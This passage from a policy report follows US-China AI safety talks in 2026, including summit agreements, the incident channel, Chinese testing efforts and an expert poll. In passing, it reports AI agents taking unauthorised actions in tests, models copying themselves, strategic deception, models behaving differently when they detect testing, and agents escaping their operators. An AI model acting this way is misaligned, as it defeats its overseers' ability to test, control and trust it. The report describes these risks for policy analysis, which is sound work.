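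Dong made a similar argument, citing an August report by Britain's AI Security Institute of 19 unauthorised actions by agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models during controlled tests. Before the summer, an essay from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a leading state think tank, cited Anthropic's Mythos while warning that loss of control could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises (AI Safety in China).

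All of these examples are American, which makes them easier for Chinese experts to cite. In 2023, an expert in Beijing who warned about losing control of AI could seem to be repeating Californian worries. After July 2026, the same warning was also a criticism of American companies, so nobody could accuse the expert of serving American interests. Helen Toner, who runs the research centre CSET in Washington, thinks the United States should take advantage of this by showing China honestly what went wrong and how it is responding. The Center for American Progress wanted the September talks to open with a technical briefing on the incident. A detailed admission of failure is more believable than another statement of principle because it is embarrassing to make.

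If Chinese officials come to see loss of control as something that happens in American laboratories, they may test Chinese systems less carefully. The Center for American Progress suspects that Beijing already thinks it has Chinese developers under control and worries more about a reckless American developer.

Dong proposes verifying first and letting trust follow. Dong writes of the usual advice to rebuild trust before cooperating that "the logic is sound, but the order is wrong". Xiao, a colleague at Tsinghua, disagrees and has called mutual trust the only viable path. Dong wants outsiders to run repeatable tests before a model is released. After release, tamper-evident records would show which model ran and what it did, and cryptography could confirm those records without revealing the model's weights. Dong concedes that much of this is immature, and that a model may behave differently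 when it detects a test.

### Testing and deployment

The clearest change in China is in research. The Shanghai AI Laboratory checked 18 advanced models from several countries against its warning signs and red lines. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* calls this a significant step forward because Chinese evaluators had paid little attention to strategic deception before. It still considers the field far less developed in China than in the United States and Britain. Other Chinese researchers have tried to measure how readily AI agents copy themselves (Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*).

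Companies have changed their promises more visibly than their practices. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) pointed out that the safety commitments 17 Chinese companies signed in December 2024 resembled the pledges developers from several countries had made in Seoul, with similar language on attacking one's own models to find severe threats. By July 2025 the commitments had 22 signatories and a revised text, which required companies to prevent risks in "frontier fields" but didn't define those risks. The revision also dropped the mention of AI agents, the systems most likely to act on their own. The organisers also published 43 common practices, which Concordia AI found too generic to show what any one company did.

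China's binding rules have changed the least. The AI clause added to its Cybersecurity Law in 2025 created no new legal requirements, and new guidelines for AI emergencies mentioned the most advanced risks only briefly. Around the same time, a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control but ranked it a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely to happen soon (Concordia AI). After Xi's speech, Lu still described China's requirements for the models themselves as modest.

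In September 2026, Concordia AI reported a staged release of Z.ai's model GLM-5.3, which may be a sign that deployment practices are changing. Z.ai co-founder Tang Jie had signed the Venice statement two years earlier. That may have influenced the release, but companies can also stage releases for commercial reasons.

China's support for open models also makes the framework's off switches harder to apply. A developer can install a circuit breaker on its own computers, but it can't shut down every copy of a model once anyone can download the weights. Xi praised open-source AI and human control in the same speech. If the two conflict, how his officials respond will reveal more than the phrase "human control" has so far. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China expects stricter tests before models are released.

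American deployment has changed more, but the scientists' vocabulary contributed less to the change. The government held back two companies' models in 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic paused training on new models after the July incidents, then largely resumed once they had strengthened their safeguards. Fear of hacking seems to have prompted much of this. Because the government's framework is secret, outsiders can't tell whether it includes any test for a model that copies itself or deceives its developers.

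Experts from both countries still think such tests need work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 100 contributors, including staff of Alibaba, Huawei, OpenAI and Anthropic. It reports that models' tendency to undermine control is now a major obstacle to safety testing in practice. The research it considers urgent includes tests that work even when a model detects that it is being tested, and red lines clear enough to apply. The scientists in Beijing had drawn their red lines more than two years earlier, and had asked for workable tests to be in place before any system came near those lines.

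## The official AI talks of 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026 and discussed AI each time. They agreed to start a government dialogue, to set up a channel for AI incidents and, according to Treasury Secretary Bessent, to keep humans involved in major military decisions. That is a lot after more than two years without official AI talks. But the agreements consist of a few sentences that each government published separately and some remarks by American officials.

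### Beijing and New York

By spring, alarm over the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model had revived official interest in talks. Relations were otherwise poor. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reports that before Trump's visit to Beijing on 13–15 May, Washington imposed sanctions on Chinese oil refineries and on three companies it accused of supplying satellite images that helped Iran strike American forces. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, also wrote a memo accusing Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal advanced AI from American companies.

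The presidents agreed to talks on AI anyway. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that Guo Jiakun, a spokesperson for China's Foreign Ministry, confirmed this on 19 May. Little happened in public for the next four months, though in late June People's Daily Online complained in *AI for good* (2026) that American institutions, companies and politicians were smearing Chinese AI and "deliberately erecting barriers" to the cooperation the presidents had agreed on.

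Officials met in New York on 20 September, during Vice-Premier He Lifeng's trade negotiations with Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer. Xinhua's report, published by China Daily as *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), has only one sentence on AI. Bessent called the meeting "very successful", according to CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026). Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that Bessent had concentrated on creating the incident channel.

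The two governments announced their one dialogue several times, so counting announcements would overstate what they had done. The presidents agreed to the dialogue in May, and on 24 September China's Commerce Ministry said its first session had taken place. Two days later, both governments announced that they were establishing it. On 10 November, Bessent presented it again as a new dialogue that Trump had ordered.

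### The two lists from Washington

Xi was in the United States from 23 to 25 September. The White House published its account, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on 25 September. China's Foreign Ministry followed on 26 September with a list, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), in which AI is the seventh item. The table gives the American wording as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

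| Subject | White House | China's Foreign Ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Warning channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| The term "super intelligence" | Both leaders agreed to use it | Not mentioned |

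The two versions of the purpose and the channel are almost identical except for the name of the technology. Officials evidently agreed on the sentences, and each side then put in its own term. Neither passage mentions a signed document, but two governments publishing the same commitment is better evidence than one government describing what the other accepted.

The shared sentences are also modest. Just before the summit, Kimmel suggested that the presidents at least affirm that catastrophic AI risks require talks between the two countries. The presidents instead wrote of "risks and benefits", which could cover anything from an engineered pandemic to better medical scans.

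The Chinese list adds that the two armed forces will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". That item doesn't mention AI, but the memorandum may matter as much as the new channel in an AI accident involving weapons, since the Chinese military left an American call unanswered in 2023. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts saw value in working groups that could keep disputes from escalating.

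### Did Xi adopt "super intelligence"?

Trump told reporters that Xi had agreed to his new name for AI, "Super Intelligence", and webindia123 reported the claim in *Trump says Xi agreed to his "Super Intelligence" rebranding of AI* (2026) before the White House put it in writing. Trump objects that "artificial" makes the intelligence sound "fake".

The Chinese texts don't support the claim. In an account of the White House talks from the Chinese service of Sputnik, a Russian state news agency, both presidents say 人工智能, the ordinary Chinese term for "artificial intelligence". In Xinhua's Chinese report of the Shenzhen meeting in November, Xi still says 人工智能, but Trump proposes cooperation on 超级智能, "super intelligence". Xinhua's English version omits Trump's remark.

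Xi may have nodded politely, but Chinese officials kept using their own word. The wording matters because "superintelligence" already means AI far more capable than people, so a channel for "SI incidents", read literally, would not cover an accident with an ordinary model.

The episode also suggests that an American claim that "both leaders agreed" on something does not commit Beijing until it also appears in a Chinese text. The claim may still be an honest report of a conversation.

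### What the incident channel could do

The channel is the most practical result of the year, but its design is mostly unknown. Berkowitz noted in September that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other. Seven weeks later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) added that public statements did not specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert.

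These details affect whether anyone would believe a message. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese bank by accident, Washington would want to say so. But it would have the same reason to call it an accident if it had ordered the break-in. Aumann raised the same objection to promises.

An early warning could do much more than a later explanation to convince Beijing that such a break-in was accidental. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Beijing starts with a 20% belief that it was an accident. If 90% of governments that had an accident would say so once caught, but 60% of deliberate attackers would say the same, hearing this explanation should raise Beijing's belief only to 27%. Attackers would be less likely to send a warning before the victim noticed anything, because it would give the victim time to defend itself. If half of the governments that had an accident would send one, but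 only 5% of attackers would, Beijing's belief should rise to 71%.

According to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), Bessent described the channel as a way for either side to warn the other promptly. This is the more believable use, but it would also be the more uncomfortable one, because a government would have to admit a failure that its rival might never have discovered. To use the channel, each government needs enough information to judge a single message and officials who will answer, but it doesn't need a good opinion of the other's AI principles.

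### The round planned for November

It is unclear whether the next round of the dialogue took place. EconoTimes described it as still due on 17 November. Xinhua's two accounts of the Shenzhen meeting two days later do not mention it, nor does AsiaOne's report of Bessent's remarks after he returned to the United States.

The governments may have counted the presidents' Shenzhen meeting as the promised exchange. The Korea Times said the promise probably referred to that meeting, and Bessent said on 10 November that the meeting would advance the dialogue. Counting it would satisfy the wording of both lists, but a few minutes between two presidents cannot replace a session where specialists compare how they test models.

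Bessent had promised something closer to such a session. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations, he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" and wanted them to compare ways of keeping human judgment in command. Nothing in the Chinese account of Shenzhen shows that this exchange had begun. In a remark that appears only in the Chinese version, Xi said that communication between the two sides' teams also had to keep up (双方团队的沟通也要跟上). This hints at a delay, but Xi was speaking about the whole relationship, so the remark may have had nothing to do with AI.

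### What the presidents agreed in Shenzhen

The most important claim of the year has the weakest documentation. AsiaOne quotes Bessent describing the agreement on military AI in three ways, all in an interview with the television channel CNBC on 20 November:

- Humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes".
- AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".
- "No major military operation" should begin without a human being involved.

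The first version is far broader than the other two. A drone that picked its own target in a minor border clash would violate it but probably not the others, because one drone strike is hardly a major operation. None of the three defines "involved", so an officer could launch an operation in the morning, let AI choose every target until evening, and still comply with the third version and perhaps the second.

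Xinhua's accounts include only Xi's general call for AI to stay under human control. The Chinese version names four Chinese officials who attended the meeting. None of them is a military officer, but the list is incomplete.

Like the claim about "super intelligence", Bessent's claim is an American account of a shared decision that the Chinese texts do not mention. It is more believable, though, because Biden and Xi had already agreed on human control over nuclear weapons decisions, Chinese diplomats have long called for responsible military AI, and a vague promise would require little of Xi. But in Lima both governments published the sentence on nuclear weapons within hours, whereas neither had explained the Shenzhen agreement by 28 November, according to Udinmwen. Until a Chinese text confirms it, the agreement is best treated as a probable oral understanding whose scope is unknown.

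Xi's phrase about human control again came from the 2021 ethical norms, and China was now using it as its official line in a meeting with an American president. No American official is on record as calling it propaganda. The phrase was vague enough to be harmless, but wording from an ethics code had at least caused no dispute.

### Kimmel's poll

Kimmel's poll of September 2026 is a rare attempt to measure what experienced people expect from such talks. It covered the seven former American officials mentioned earlier, who had taken part in government dialogues with China under Obama, Trump or Biden, and six people who work on AI safety or take part in Track II talks about it. Some of the 12 topics came from Siddiqui and colleagues' comparison of documents.

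Each person scored every topic from 1 to 5 for feasibility and for value. Feasibility was the chance that a government dialogue would lead to meaningful progress, and value was the topic's importance in reducing serious risks from advanced AI.

Both groups valued cooperation but disagreed about whether it could work. The former officials gave better than even odds only to nuclear risk and to repairing open-source software, while the Track II group was more hopeful about nearly every topic and also thought the topics more urgent. When Kimmel combined feasibility and value, four topics came out ahead:

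- the risk that current or coming models will help people make chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons;
- controls on models to protect biosecurity;
- risks from non-state actors;
- nuclear risk.

Kimmel explains that the first three can be discussed in technical terms and that the two governments' interests in them generally align. But of the four leading topics, the former negotiators gave only nuclear risk a better than even chance of success. The other three ranked high because people thought them important or because the Track II group was more optimistic, so they are better seen as the topics most worth trying than as the most likely to succeed.

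Each group had its own reason to lean the way it did. The former officials had taken part in dialogues that collapsed after a crisis or ended in promises nobody could enforce. The Track II participants work on conversations that have lasted but don't commit any government. The former officials' experience is closer to the question Kimmel asked, but it comes mostly from other subjects, and they may underestimate how much the incidents of 2026 had changed official attitudes.

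The scores are rough because so few people answered. If one of seven officials had rated a topic 4 instead of 2, the group's average would have risen by nearly 0.3 on a five-point scale, enough to reorder topics with similar scores. Kimmel recruited all 13 respondents through professional contacts and, for the second group, referrals as well. Kimmel polled no Chinese officials, so the feasibility scores are American guesses about what Beijing would accept. Everyone answered before the two governments agreed on the incident channel.

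### Which obstacles concern ethics codes?

The chip restrictions of 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, also covered chips in overseas data centres that rent computing power to Chinese customers. Bessent said the best Nvidia chip China could buy under licence was still the H200, the company's second tier, and that Chinese buyers had placed few orders for it as China tried to build its own chip industry.

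Beijing did not cancel the meeting over chip restrictions, which suggests that they do not make talks impossible. Xi received Trump, and the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship. Xinhua's accounts do not mention chips. The restrictions may still limit what Beijing is willing to offer once talks begin, as they seem to have done in Geneva, but the dispute over them is about power and markets rather than ethics codes.

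The accusation of copying could do more damage to the dialogue's practical work. Kratsios's memo called it theft, and the American hawks Kimmel describes complain of distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. An official who believes that Chinese laboratories do this on a large scale will be reluctant to show them how American laboratories test unreleased models, which is the exchange Bessent said he expected. Distrust could therefore block a specific form of cooperation, but this distrust concerns what Chinese companies do with American technology, and a better ethics code would do little to reduce it.

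Trump has a more general objection, which would apply even to a perfectly trustworthy partner. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) reports that he warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation. In September he had been reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. A president who thinks this way is in the last row of the game of restraint described earlier, where restraint isn't worthwhile however much he trusts the rival.

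Trump accepted the incident channel and, by Bessent's account, human involvement in military decisions. Neither slows down American AI companies. His objection therefore rules out agreements that would delay a new model, but not narrow ones on incident warnings and military command.

Beijing resists terms set by Washington. It kept its own name for the dialogue, and Xi told Trump in September that the two countries should each play to their strengths instead of guarding against each other (各展所长而不是相互设防), which reads like a complaint about export controls. Kimmel expects Beijing to resist larger bargains too, such as Plan A, a scenario in which the two countries declare their computing power and pause AI training by 2029. Kimmel warns that China may see such proposals as a covert way to contain its rise, and compares this with nuclear weapons, where Beijing seems to prefer to catch up rather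 than negotiate "from 'behind'". If the comparison holds, Beijing might bargain more readily as the gap between the two countries' models narrows.

Two complaints do come close to being about the ethics codes. One is that Beijing may mean something different by words such as "secure and controllable". Negotiators can deal with this by describing actions instead. The other is that Chinese models carry authoritarian values. Kimmel accepts that the two governments will never agree about censorship and recommends leaving it out of the talks. Washington could respond to it with countermeasures at home and by spreading American AI abroad.

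The presidents met despite these disputes, and the disputes over chips, copying and the AI race most influenced what they could agree on. People distrust the codes, but no official on record in 2026 gave that distrust as the reason for refusing or delaying a round of talks.

### The hawkish case

Some American policymakers think holding talks at all is a mistake. According to Kimmel, they see China as the greatest AI safety risk, and they expect Beijing to use talks to stall. Kimmel adds that both governments may want to talk without doing anything, because a dialogue gives them something to list in a summit document. The repeated announcements of 2026 fit that pattern fairly well.

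The argument about delay is harder to apply to this case. Stalling is harmful if it holds up something better, and hawks would have to identify what the talks are holding up. It can't be a binding international agreement on AI, since Trump rejects global rules. His administration also tightened chip restrictions on 16 November, in the week of a summit, which is evidence against the fear that Washington will postpone such restrictions to protect the talks. A future administration might be more willing to postpone them.

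Their point about past promises is stronger. Beijing's record on the 2015 cyber-theft pledge gives Americans good reason to doubt an agreement that nobody can check, such as the Shenzhen understanding. An American general who relied on it, for example by assuming that a fast Chinese attack must have had human approval, would be taking a serious risk. The United States should therefore avoid depending on the promise, but it can still discuss it.

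Talks could also create false comfort at home, because a president who can point to a dialogue and a hotline may feel less pressure to pay for better defences or stricter testing. This danger is hard to measure, but it is a good reason to judge the dialogue by what officials do between summits.

### The case for limited talks

Supporters of limited talks ask for much less than a treaty. Kimmel wants one working group on one or two subjects, starting with easy exchanges of information about incidents each government has seen and the lessons it drew. If those went well, the group could move on to closer technical work. Kimmel also wants Washington to seek public comments on the agenda from companies, scientists and safety organisations, as it did for the new US-China Board of Trade after the May summit. One useful question would be which safety efforts are less likely to succeed without the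 other government's involvement.

Chow reported that former officials hoped in July to gain insight into China from the talks, but China would learn about America in the same way. The exchange therefore has to benefit both governments, and sharing information about incidents probably would. Each government would gain more from hearing about a new way for AI agents to escape their operators than it would lose by describing one it had found itself, as long as it left out details that would help an attacker.

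Kimmel also wants export controls to stay in the economic talks, where they already have a place, so that a safety dialogue does not turn into an argument about chips. But the two governments have put AI safety into the economic talks too. He Lifeng and Bessent deal with tariffs, chips and AI incidents at the same meetings, so either can easily trade one for another or let a quarrel over one delay the rest. A separate technical group that reported to them would reduce this problem and still have the backing of officials with access to both presidents.

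### What Chinese experts want

Chinese writers on the subject mostly favour talks, and their conditions concern Washington's behaviour. For example, CCTV demands rules that bind American companies equally, Cai objects to intrusive audits, and People's Daily Online complains about smears.

Washington could easily meet some of these conditions. It could publish the criteria it uses to restrict its own companies' models, which would help American companies too. It could also leave training data and weights out of the first working group, as most American proposals already do. Washington is much less likely to end the accusations, because American officials will keep making them if Chinese laboratories are copying American models on a large scale. Beijing could reasonably ask for evidence of the copying, but it could not reasonably ask officials to stop talking about it.

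The Chinese suggestions for what the talks should cover overlap with Kimmel's results. A paper from Tsinghua University proposes two areas of shared risk, cyber incidents and the misuse of biology by small groups or individuals. The incident channel could handle cyber incidents if someone staffs it. The misuse of biology does not yet appear in any text the two governments have published together.

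Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they also have to settle import duties and the future of their tariff truce.
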